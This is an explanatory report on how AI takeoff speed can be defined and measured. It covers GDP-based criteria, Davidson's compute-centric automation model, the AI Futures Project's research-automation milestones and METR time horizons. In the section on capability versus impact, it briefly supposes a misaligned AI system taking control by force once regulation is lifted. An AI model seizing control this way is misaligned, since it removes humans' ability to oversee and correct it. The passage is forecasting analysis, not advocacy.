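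Yudkowsky goes further than Kokotajlo. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ended abruptly, in which case growth would give no warning.

Output might also lag for less dramatic reasons. Cowen (2025) points out in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* that less productive sectors tend to become a larger share of the economy over time. Governments run or subsidise many of these sectors, and he doesn't expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. The world could then have very strong AI tools for years without rapid growth.

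Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) compares the economy to a car whose slowest parts limit its top speed. Software spending is about 2% of the US economy, so even free software might not expand the economy by much. If software output doubled every year and remained 2% of spending, it would add about two percentage points to annual growth, which is large by ordinary standards but far less than a four-year doubling requires.

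This argument is stronger for AI that only writes software than for AI that can do every job. Once AI and robots can replace people in nearly all work, few slow sectors are left to hold growth back, and standard economic models often predict explosive growth. But the criterion depends on the years before that, when bottlenecks could matter most. If bottlenecks keep growth near 3% until AI can do almost everything and then all disappear at once, takeoff will be fast by Christiano's criterion, even if AI itself improved gradually.

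Davidson deals with this problem in the *Takeoff speeds report* by separating a takeoff in AI capabilities from a takeoff in AI's impact on the world. Regulation or a shortage of equipment can delay the impact without delaying the capabilities. Christiano's criterion measures only the impact.

### How to measure output when prices collapse

Even if growth arrived in time, statisticians might disagree about how fast it was. To compare output across years, they have to add up different goods, and the growth rate they get depends on how much weight they give each good.

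Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can make cheaper and half on goods whose prices don't change. If AI makes the first group ten times cheaper, the same money buys 1.82 times as much of the original basket of goods. If AI makes the first group 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys 2.00 times as much. The second AI is a thousand times better than the first at making those goods, but output measured this way is only 10% higher.

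Whether output has doubled can depend on which year's prices are used to measure it. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines an economy that produces three units of apples and three of brass, each priced at $1 a unit. A year later, a new technique has cut the price of brass to 10 cents a unit and people produce 15 units of it, while the price and quantity of apples are unchanged. Output triples from $6 to $18 at the first year's prices, but grows only about 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50, at the second year's.

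At the first year's prices, output rises from $6 to $18, a threefold increase. At the second year's prices, it rises from $3.30 to $4.50, a 1.36-fold increase. Output therefore more than doubles within the year by the first method but not by the second.

Wentworth concludes that the smoothness of past growth is almost no evidence of whether an AI takeoff will be smooth. Statisticians often measure output at recent prices, which give little weight to anything that has become very cheap. After a huge jump in AI, the figures would mostly track whatever AI had not made cheaper, such as old master paintings, so growth might still look steady.

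A commenter under *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* objected that many countries now use "chain-weighting", which updates the prices every year instead of using a single base year. The version used for official US figures takes the geometric mean of growth at the old prices and growth at the new ones. For the apples and brass, that gives a growth factor of 2.02, so output has slightly more than doubled.

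Chain-weighting solves much of the problem of choosing a base year, but output still doesn't measure how much AI has changed the world. Another commenter argued that real output should give less weight to goods that have become abundant, because people value one more unit of them less. This weighting works well for small changes over short periods, but it's less reliable when a technology changes much of the economy at once. In a third commenter's example, a company starts selling a cheap pill that gives everyone 30 more years of good health. The pill adds little to output because of its low price, and much of the healthcare industry collapses, so measured growth could be negative even though people are much better off.

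AI research raises a similar question because most of its value lies in what it will make possible later. If companies use most of their AI to build better AI, a statistician who values that work at what companies pay for it may see little growth until shortly before takeoff, while one who values it by its future benefits could see rapid growth years earlier. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that takeoff will be fast by some reasonable ways of valuing AI research and slow by others. He thinks a fast takeoff is fairly unlikely if measured output includes the research's full expected value.

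The choice would matter less if AI already brought in a lot of revenue from other work. World output is somewhat over $100 trillion a year. If AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative, Christiano thinks takeoff would very likely be slow by his criterion. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how much investors valued the prospects of future AI.

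## Time from partial to full automation of tasks

Takeoff can also be measured by how much of people's work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that work. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) counts the years from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Many narrow systems could reach the end point together, so no single system has to be human-level.

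A cognitive task is any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could do remotely. For example, a plumber does cognitive work when diagnosing a leak and deciding how to fix it, though tightening the joint is physical.

### What "could readily automate 20%" means

Davidson weights each task by its share of all the money people earned in 2020. If tasks counted equally, the result would depend on how finely someone divided the work. For example, splitting driving into a hundred small tasks would make a self-driving car count as automating a hundred tasks instead of one. With weights based on pay, those hundred tasks add up to the same share that driving had as a single task.

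The 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, as Davidson says. AI might reach 5% through one or two isolated successes, such as driving, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. About half of the world's $100 trillion annual output went to workers, so at 20%, AI could add a fifth of that half, or about $10 trillion a year.

AI can "readily" do a task only if reorganising the workplace to use it would be profitable, and organisations could finish doing so within a year if they made it a priority. Suppose an AI can write a presentation only from a plan in a special format. If preparing the plan takes as much effort as writing the presentation, the AI can't readily do the task.

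To automate a task, AI must be able to do it at the scale people do. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of people writing a billion emails a day. One AI that writes excellent emails can perform the task, but AI can automate it only if there are enough chips to run enough copies to replace all the human writers.

Because the threshold depends on profitability, it doesn't correspond to a single level of AI ability. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates the share of pay for computer-vision tasks, such as inspecting products, that goes to tasks companies would fully automate. With equally capable AI, the share is 2.4% if each firm has to build its own system and 95.8% if one system can serve the whole economy. If other kinds of work followed the same pattern, AI could be far below Davidson's starting point or well past it, depending on how widely firms shared their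 systems.

### Capability, deployment and impact

Davidson's measure concerns capability (what AI could do), rather than deployment (what people use it for) or impact (how much the world changes as a result). The three can differ widely. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga (2026), in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach*, cite an estimate by Massenkoff and McCrory that language models could in theory handle 94% of computer and mathematical tasks, while observed use of Anthropic's Claude covered 33%.

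Economic impact may lag further behind. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 economic indicators, including productivity, interest rates and electricity generation. In June 2026 it found no decisive evidence of takeoff. Seven indicators were neutral, three gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. Those two, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' fixed assets, were continuing long upward trends.

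Davidson thinks impact probably matters more than capability but is harder to forecast. To predict it, a forecaster must also guess how long obstacles will delay AI's use, and these delays may differ by field. For example, a shortage of laboratory equipment could hold back new technology without preventing a government from using AI to gain a large military advantage.

AI's impact could be more sudden than the rise in its capabilities. Companies might adopt advanced AI faster than they adopted weaker AI, which would compress the impact into a shorter period. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy until a misaligned system takes control by force. Nearly all the impact would then come at once, even if capabilities had risen over many years.

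Nobody can directly observe what share of tasks AI is capable of automating. Davidson judged in 2023 that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, partly because the AI market was worth only $10–100 billion, while automating 1% would be worth about $500 billion a year. This inference estimates capability from deployment, so it could miss abilities that companies had not yet learned to use.

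Direct tests have their own problems. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga find that 40.2% of US working time, weighted by its importance to the economy, goes to tasks that need no physical equipment, face no professional or legal barrier, and would take a worker half as long with AI. But halving the time a worker spends on a task is much easier than replacing the worker.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI's answers to realistic text-based tasks. Across 41 models, 60% of the answers were at least minimally sufficient without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. These are shares of answers, not of pay, and the researchers selected tasks that language models might help with, so the results don't show that AI has passed Davidson's 20%. They do show how much any such figure depends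 on the required quality.

### Converting the gap into years

To forecast the length of takeoff, Davidson first estimates how much harder it is to build the AI at the end point than the one at the starting point. He measures difficulty in "effective compute", the computation used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, effective compute doubles. (The conversion is less clear when a new method can do things the old one couldn't do at any scale.)

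Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three quantities:

Effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Because the quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. The length of takeoff is then

Years = gap in effective compute / average growth rate of effective compute

with both measured in factors of ten.

Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do all tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2-fold) each year, takeoff lasts 4/0.5 = 8 years.

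Now suppose AI starts to speed up research, tripling the growth rate halfway across the gap. The first two factors of ten still take four years, but the last two take only 2/1.5 = 1.3 years, so takeoff lasts 5.3 years. Even if the second half took no time, takeoff would last four years. AI's early help, when it can do only a small part of the work, can therefore affect the length of takeoff as much as the far greater help it gives later.

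In Davidson's full model, the growth rate rises continuously as AI automates more research and more of the economy. Davidson also assumes that research on AI software and chips is somewhat easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, it might already have automated 40% of tasks in AI research.

| Davidson's method | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without help from AI | 8 years |
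| Full model without help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model with help from AI | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3 years |

The full model initially gives a longer takeoff than the simple calculation because it includes bottlenecks that the calculation leaves out. The simulations bring the estimate back down, partly because Davidson redrew most of the inputs whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. This left a smaller typical gap between partial and full automation.

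The size of the gap is the weakest part of the calculation. Davidson considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. At half an order of magnitude per year, crossing the gap would take two to 16 years, not counting any speedup from AI. Differences in how much training AI needs for various language tests suggested a gap of about five orders of magnitude, while the relationship between human brain size and IQ suggested two or three.

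*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to combining these estimates. The work that is easiest for AI and the work that is hardest for it may differ far more than the work of two people with different IQs, so the brain-size comparison gives only a minimum for the gap. The reviewer argues that if several kinds of evidence each give a minimum, a forecaster should use the largest instead of something in between. That would make the estimated gap wider and the predicted takeoff slower. But the reviewer also thinks there is a good chance of a much faster takeoff, because a new algorithmic trick could let developers skip much of the gap.

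A wider gap can bring full automation sooner, even though it makes takeoff longer. If the effective compute needed for full automation is fixed, a wider gap means that AI reaches 20% automation earlier and has longer to speed up research.

### The forecast of 2023

Davidson's simulations gave a median takeoff of 2.9 years, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years, assuming full automation by 2100. His own median estimate was 3 years, but his 80% range was wider, from 0.3 to 20 years, because he gave more probability to a sudden jump in capability and to ordinary delays that the model left out.

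The result depends heavily on how much training full automation requires. When Davidson reduced his median estimate of that requirement by a factor of 100,000, the simulated median fell to 1.7 years. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he wrote that with the lower requirement he would give a takeoff of less than a year about a 40% chance.

Some of the model's inputs soon looked out of date. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential at a particular moment and then spend far more. In June 2023, Astral Codex Ten reported that he guessed this would happen around 2034, and already considered that much too late.

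In December 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that, with his settings, Davidson's model had originally predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms had improved faster than he expected. With newer data, the model's median dates for AGI were in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

That is a change in timelines, and the group did not give a new length for the takeoff from 20% to 100%. Faster growth would shorten the takeoff if it continued across the same gap. But some of the growth came from companies spending more on training, and they can't keep up that rate of increase forever. If most of the possible increase happens before AI reaches 20%, the rest of the takeoff could be slower.

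### AI's share of the world economy

Baumann's *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* proposes tracking the share of world economic activity attributable to autonomous AI. The length of takeoff could be defined as the time this share takes to rise from 10% to 90%. To see whether AI's spread was speeding up, one could compare the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90%.

Like Grace, Baumann expects AI to be far past human level at most tasks by the time it matches people at all of them, so he thinks "human-level AI" would mark the end of the transition rather than its beginning. AI's share of the economy can rise before then, whether the AI is one powerful system or millions of small ones.

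Baumann's impact measure excludes ordinary software, so using it requires deciding which systems act autonomously. It also requires dividing the credit when people and AI work together. Baumann acknowledges both difficulties but thinks people can make reasonable intuitive judgements. For cases where companies could use AI but don't, he suggests asking what share it could take over, which would turn his measure into a capability measure much like Davidson's.

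The harder problem is that AI may be cheap. Suppose the world's work would cost $100 if people did all of it. AI takes over half, and competition pushes its price down to a tenth of what people charged. Customers now pay people $50 and AI $5, so AI's share of spending is 9%. Later AI does 90% of the work at a hundredth of the human price. Customers then pay people $10 and AI 90 cents, so AI's share falls to 8%. Takeoff still hasn't started by Baumann's measure, even though AI does most of the work.

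Valuing AI's work at what people would have charged for it gives 50% and then 90%, which seems closer to what Baumann had in mind. But that price becomes hypothetical once people no longer do the work, and nobody would have bought a billion AI-written reports at human rates. Another approach is to add up how much AI has saved customers in each industry, though prices also fall for other reasons.

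Baumann would also measure the length of takeoff in units other than calendar years. In "economic time", a year is the world economy's normal annual growth, about 3.5%. If output doubles twice during a takeoff of five calendar years, the takeoff lasts about 40 economic years, because two doublings normally take that long. If regulation kept growth at its usual rate during the same five years, the takeoff would last only five economic years. Oddly, AI that changed the economy less would then seem to have taken off faster. The measure also stops working if the economy shrinks.

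"Political time" instead counts changes in the relative power of people, institutions and values. Ten political years contain ten times as much change as an average year does now. Baumann notes that how long this much change normally takes depends on whether changes accumulate or partly cancel out. If they behave like a random walk, net change grows with the square root of time, so ten times as much change as in one year would normally take 100 calendar years. He finds it plausible that takeoff will be quite fast in calendar time but much slower in economic or political time.

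### The last few percent

Weighting tasks by pay affects when AI can automate 20% of them, but not when it can automate 100%. A task that accounts for a millionth of all pay can delay full automation as long as one that accounts for a tenth. Suppose AI could automate 20% of tasks in 2028, 95% in 2031 and the last 5% only in 2041. Takeoff would last 13 years by Davidson's definition, but three years if it were defined as ending at 95%.

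Results from Mertens and colleagues suggest that the final part of automation could be slow. They estimate that AI's average failure rate on text-based tasks halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If that continued, cutting failures from 40% to 10% would take about four to six years, and cutting them from 10% to 1% would take another seven to nine. Failures would never reach zero under this trend. Davidson often writes "~100%", which allows for slightly less than full automation, but setting the cut-off at 99% instead of 99.9% could change the length of takeoff by years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives an explicit cut-off, though only for AI research.

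The last tasks to be automated may be the most important, which is a reason not to stop measuring at 90%, as Baumann does. In a simplified version of Davidson's model, people move to whatever work AI can't do, and automating a share *x* of tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − *x*). Automating 75% of tasks raises output at least fourfold, 95% at least 20-fold and 99% at least 100-fold. Going from 95% to 99% therefore multiplies output by more than automating the first 75% did.

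Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". In their model, even infinite output from most tasks leaves total output finite if people still have to do the rest. When they simulate an economy in which every industry automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth accelerates for decades but explodes only around 2060, when AI and other machines take over the last weak links, so a takeoff measure that stopped at 90% of tasks automated would miss the explosion.

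### New tasks

Davidson's weights describe the work of 2020, but people will do different work by the time AI can automate all of it. Suppose AI can do every task from 2020, but a third of workers' pay comes from newer tasks that AI can't do. AI would then be able to do 100% of tasks by Davidson's measure, but only 67% of current work, measured by pay. If people keep inventing tasks that AI can't do, the current share might never reach 100%.

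Updating the weights every year reduces a task's weight as AI makes the task cheaper. Measuring output at recent prices has the same drawback. The reviewer of Davidson's report suggested repeating the analysis with weights from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the choice of year matters.

Jones and Tonetti define tasks broadly so that no new ones appear. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor, so the tractor is a new way of doing an old task. But AI may do only part of a broad task, which makes the automated share harder to calculate. Davidson uses the smallest possible tasks for that reason, but these are the most likely to disappear or be replaced.

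AI may also do valuable work that people never could. Suppose it produces as much as the whole human economy, entirely through new kinds of work, while everyone keeps their old job. AI's share would then be 50% by Baumann's measure, which he suggests might be enough to count as human-level AI, but it could still be zero by Davidson's measure.

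## Time between milestones in automating AI research

Some forecasters measure takeoff by how long AI takes to pass a series of milestones in automating AI research. They set the rest of the economy aside because most of its work doesn't help anyone build better AI. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025) defined four such milestones to support the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*. The group's later forecasts use revised versions of them.

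### The milestones of April 2025

A superhuman coder can do all the coding that AI research requires, though people may still have to decide which experiments are worth running. The definition also requires that the company can use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 200 researchers would have 6,000 copies, which together could do as much coding as 180,000 people of its best coder's ability.

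A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same conditions for speed, numbers and cost, but can do the best human researcher's whole job. The main extra skill it needs is "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn the right lessons from them.

A superintelligent AI researcher must be twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median researcher, measured in doublings of the value of their work. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, that gap is two doublings. The AI's work must then be four doublings above the best researcher's, or worth 16 times as much.

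Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to meet a similar standard at every cognitive task, measured against the best and median professionals in the whole field. This standard is low for tasks where professionals differ little in ability. If the best professional is 10% better than the median, an AI needs to be only 21% better than the best.

### How human-only years shrink to months

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long the company's researchers would need without AI's help or an increase in computing power. They then adjusted for the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI's help.

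| Milestone | Median date (80% range) | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) |
| SAR | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
| ASI | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | |

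These April 2025 forecasts assumed that the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. The median forecast was for a takeoff of about a year, but the 80% range ran from three months to more than 70 years.

The four-year estimate for the first step combines several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a SAR, or very close to one. They gave a 25% chance that it would only need new training environments, which people could build in about two years. In the remaining cases, the missing skills would require either much more computation or a scientific advance, such as a way for AI to learn from less data, and they thought this would take people about five years.

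The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during the step because the AI is improving, so four human-only years of work take between 0.16 calendar years (at a constant 25) and 0.8 (at a constant 5). If the multiplier grows by the same percentage with each human-only year of work, the first year of work takes 60 days, the second 40, the third 27 and the fourth 18, for a total of 145 days, or 0.4 years. If it rises by equal amounts instead, the step takes 0.32 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulations, which included the 15% chance of no gap, gave a median of 0.3 years. Forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave 0.55.

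The later steps shrink even more. The 19 human-only years become 0.3 calendar years, and the 95 become 0.16, or about two months, so the step that would take humans the longest on their own is the quickest.

The estimate of 19 years depends heavily on the guess for the previous step. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI researchers by a fixed factor. They supposed that reaching an AI as good as the median researcher takes 10 years' worth of human research, and reaching a SAR takes five more. Total research therefore has to grow 1.5-fold to cross the gap between the median researcher and the best. The next gap is twice as large, so crossing it takes another 1.5<sup>2</sup> = 2.25-fold increase, from 15 years' worth to about 34, which is 19 more years. If the SAR had taken 10 extra years instead of five, the next step would take 60 years.

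The uncertainty grows accordingly, with an 80% range for the human-only time of 2.3 to 380 years for the second step and 2.4 to a million years for the third. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, that the method's biggest weakness was that it is hard to know how to ask about human-only time.

### What changed in December 2025

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with a new model and changed the definitions.

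| April 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: 30 times as many copies as human researchers, each 30 times as fast as the best coder, for 5% of the company's computing power | Automated Coder: as productive alone as all the human coders would be without AI, for 5% of computing power |
| SAR: the best researcher's ability, with the same 30-fold conditions | SAR: an Automated Coder whose research taste matches a team made up entirely of top researchers, for 1% of computing power |
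| No milestone for matching experts in every field | Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI: twice the best-to-median gap at every cognitive task | ASI: twice the gap at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Dropping the 30-fold conditions makes the Automated Coder easier to reach than the superhuman coder, so a takeoff measured from it is longer. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) informally describes the new milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This compares AI alone with people alone, and Lifland told AXRP that people might still be useful after that point. No company is likely to try both options, so someone will have to judge when AI has passed the milestone.

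An AI system qualifies as TED-AI if, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs that exist in the United States today. It must be able to do any 10% of those jobs at the same time using half of the country's AI computing power, but it doesn't have to do them all at once. The 95% threshold prevents a few hard-to-automate jobs from delaying the milestone for years, which could happen under Davidson's definition of full automation.

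To count as ASI, an AI must do the same share of jobs at a much higher level. The AI Futures Project also changed its definition of the median professional, because the old one depended on how large and how skilled each profession was. The median professional is now the person who would rank in the middle at a job if everyone who took the SAT, an American college admissions test, had trained for it.

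The superintelligent AI researcher remains an intermediate milestone, but its lead over human researchers is now measured in standard deviations. If a company's top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be nine above it. In a normal distribution, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be that good, so the definition uses a hypothetical pool of researchers drawn from parallel Earths.

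### Forecasts of the interval

The December model gave slower takeoffs than the April forecast. With Lifland's settings, it gave a 26% chance of going from Automated Coder to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% in his own forecast, mainly because the model left out AI's help with designing and making hardware.

The forecast takeoff became slower mostly because the group changed how it estimated AI's progress in research taste, looking at how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other skills. In the April forecast, each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 1.2 times as long if only research taste improved. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take 17 months at the old ratio and 45 at the new one. Growth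 in computing power, which the April forecast left out, offsets some of this slowdown. It also makes very slow takeoffs less likely, because progress continues even if the software feedback loop fades.

Part of the apparent slowdown arises because the April forecast assumed a superhuman coder in 2027, while the new model's simulations include other arrival dates. In the new model, early arrival tends to go with fast takeoff. Only 17% of all the simulations had doublings that sped up at least as sharply as in the April forecast, but 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027 did. Kokotajlo isn't sure this correlation is right, because he thinks that if automation comes late, the computing power accumulated by then could make takeoff extremely fast.

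The April forecast had treated new algorithms as almost immediately usable. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added the time it takes to train a new model using those algorithms. This delay matters most in the fastest takeoffs. If successive doublings of research speed take four months, two months, one month and so on, ten of them take just under eight months. Adding a one-month training run to each brings the total to almost 18 months. If each doubling instead takes two years, the same training runs add only 10 months to 20 years. A company could put several improvements into one run, or use better algorithms to shorten it, so the real delay might be smaller, but it would still limit how fast the feedback loop can go.

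Brendan Halstead, who gave his first full forecast in that update, thought the model might be missing other delays too, so he imposed a minimum of six months from Automated Coder to TED-AI in a quarter of the simulations. To allow for AI's help with hardware, he also gave each simulation a randomly chosen maximum of two years, five years, ten years or infinity. This halves the share of takeoffs that last more than five years. The adjustments are rough, but they show that he doubted the model's shortest and longest takeoffs.

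Lifland and Kokotajlo instead made their takeoff faster than the model's. In the interview published that month, Lifland gave a median of two years from Automated Coder to ASI, with a one-in-five chance that it would take more than about ten. He recorded the interview before the AI Futures Project released its July 2026 scenario, so these figures don't reflect the new training step.

Kokotajlo's forecasts for individual milestones are close together. In April 2026, he moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give his median for the full automation of AI research, as of late July, as the end of 2028. In August, a commenter on the new forecasts put his median for TED-AI less than two and a half years away, or by early 2029. The first and last of these dates are well under a year apart, but that gap may not be the takeoff length he expects,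 because the medians come from different months. Subtracting them could be misleading even if they came from the same month.

### Why median dates can't be subtracted

In the AXRP interview, Lifland's median dates were about 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for TED-AI. His median for the time between them was about 1.25 years, not three. These figures are consistent because the median of a difference need not equal the difference between the medians.

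Suppose a forecaster thinks that five futures are equally likely:

| Future | Automated Coder | TED-AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| B | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| C | 2032 | 2040 | 8 years |
| D | 2034 | 2035 | 1 year |
| E | 2040 | 2050 | 10 years |
| **Median** | **2032** | **2035** | **1 year** |

The median dates for the Automated Coder and TED-AI are three years apart, but takeoff lasts one year in three of the five futures and doesn't last three years in any of them. The mismatch arises because the two medians come from different futures, C for the Automated Coder and D for TED-AI.

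The gap between median dates is longer than the median interval here because a few takeoffs are very slow. They push some TED-AI dates back by many years, and no takeoff can be short enough to compensate, since an interval can't be negative. With other distributions, the gap could be too short instead. Averages don't have this problem. The average dates in the table are 4.2 years apart, which is also the average interval. But a small chance of a takeoff lasting centuries can greatly increase an average, which is why forecasters usually prefer medians.

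The April 2025 forecast shows the same effect. Its median intervals of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years add up to about nine months, but its median date for ASI is 13 months after the superhuman coder. A forecast of the interval itself is the best source for a forecaster's expected takeoff length.

### Milestones that coincide or change order

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) must by definition be able to code, so it can't arrive before the Automated Coder. If AI masters research taste in 2027 and coding in 2029, both milestones arrive in 2029 and the interval between them is zero, even though the skills came two years apart.

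Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research, an evaluation group, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste. The researchers could verify the answers to the tasks, so the result may not extend to choosing a company's research direction. But if AI research taste is already at that level, a short interval between the first two milestones would be weak evidence of how fast AI was improving.

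METR avoids the problem in its simpler model by treating coding and research taste as one skill. As a result, the model can forecast when AI will automate research but not how fast takeoff will be afterwards. To forecast takeoff speed, the AI Futures Project's model relies on further gains in research taste, which it has to track separately. METR also objects that changing one assumption, about how much easier it gets to double the length of task AI can handle, could move the AI Futures Project's forecast for its Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. The August update made the forecast less dependent on this assumption by adding two other ways to estimate the date, from coding speed-ups and from revenue. All three methods gave similar dates.

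The order of the later milestones is less certain. An AI could far surpass the best AI researchers but still be worse than a good lawyer at legal work, or it could match experts in every field before it far surpassed the best of them at AI research. The AI Futures Project says its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly. If other skills lag behind research, the model will predict TED-AI and ASI too early.

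The forecasters expect the lag to be short. They argue that long research projects require planning skills that are useful everywhere, and that an AI able to learn from little data could quickly pick up a new field. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither includes an estimate of how long the transfer would take. A critic complained that such an important step had little support, and one of the forecasters agreed that they had not justified it thoroughly.

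People also disagree about what counts as AI research. One critic of the April 2025 forecast took it to mean the work of someone with a doctorate in machine learning, and was surprised when a defender said that a SAR would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. The forecasters said the milestone covers whatever researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to make AI better at AI research, though they were inclined to leave out data collection.

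The critic worried that neglected tasks would become what Jones and Tonetti call weak links. If AI can't speed up 1% of the work, research can't go more than 100 times faster. The defender replied that a SAR can, by definition, do everything the human researchers could, so no such tasks remain. By that definition, an AI that still needs people for the last 1% isn't a SAR. A broader definition of research therefore makes the SAR arrive later, and the takeoff measured from that point may look faster.

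If AI research is defined narrowly enough to exclude data collection, a company could have a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and still be waiting for human experts to write its training data.

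## Choosing the scale on which capability is measured

Milestones show when AI reaches particular abilities. To tell whether progress is speeding up, forecasters often plot a capability score against time and check whether the curve gets steeper. But the shape of the curve depends on the scale they choose, because capability has no natural unit.

Capabilities can't be added together the way lengths can. Two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod, but two weak mathematicians can't be combined in the same way to make a strong one. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but showing how much better takes a further assumption, because any rescaling that keeps the models in the same order fits the same ranking.

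### Five models on three scales

Suppose a company releases one model a year and gives each the same 60-question test. The questions run from easiest to hardest, and the time a skilled person needs to answer one doubles every ten questions. Each model gets every question right up to some point and every question after it wrong.

| Model | Year | Right answers | Time a person needs for the hardest question answered | Right answers per wrong answer |
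|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 2 minutes | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 4 minutes | 0.5 |
| C | 3 | 30 | 8 minutes | 1 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 16 minutes | 2 |
| E | 5 | 50 | 32 minutes | 5 |

The number of right answers rises linearly, while the time a person would need rises exponentially. If the next model, in year 6, answers all 60 questions, its ratio of right to wrong answers becomes infinite, even though it gains ten right answers like every model before it.

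E's improvement on D is equal to B's improvement on A when measured in right answers. It is eight times as large when measured in minutes and ten times as large when measured by the ratio of right to wrong answers. If the company plotted the logarithm of the number of right answers, progress would seem to be slowing down.

More testing wouldn't settle which scale is correct. A forecaster can prefer a scale because it tracks something people care about, such as the speed of AI research, but then needs evidence that it does.

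### Time horizon

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks that skilled people have already completed and works out how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. Requiring higher reliability shortens the horizon considerably. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours for 50% reliability and one hour for 80%.

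Task length is naturally measured in hours, but ability may not be proportional to it. If it were, every doubling of the time horizon would be as large an advance as all earlier progress combined. A logarithmic scale instead counts each doubling as an equal advance, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

Some forecasters expect the time horizon to become infinite while AI's ability is still finite. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its chance of finishing a task falls below 50% once the task takes more than about 69 hours, so its time horizon is 69 hours. If it halves its rate of mistakes, its time horizon doubles to 138 hours. But if it learns to notice and repair every mistake, its success rate stays above 50% however long the task is. Its time horizon is then infinite, though it may be no cleverer than the people METR compares it with.

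The AI Futures Project argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the time-horizon trend "should eventually shoot to infinity". Todd reports that many people think an AI able to plan and correct itself for several weeks should be able to do so for several months. A commenter on Todd's post had come to doubt this, because a junior programmer who can finish a multi-week task often can't lead a project that lasts years. That is a good reason to expect the steep part of the curve to come later, but it doesn't rule out an infinite time horizon, because AI might eventually learn senior programmers' skills too.

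The disagreement greatly affects forecasts. If a 16-hour time horizon doubles every six months, it reaches about eight working years after five years. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take exactly five years in total, and the time horizon becomes infinite. That could happen even if AI research did not speed up.

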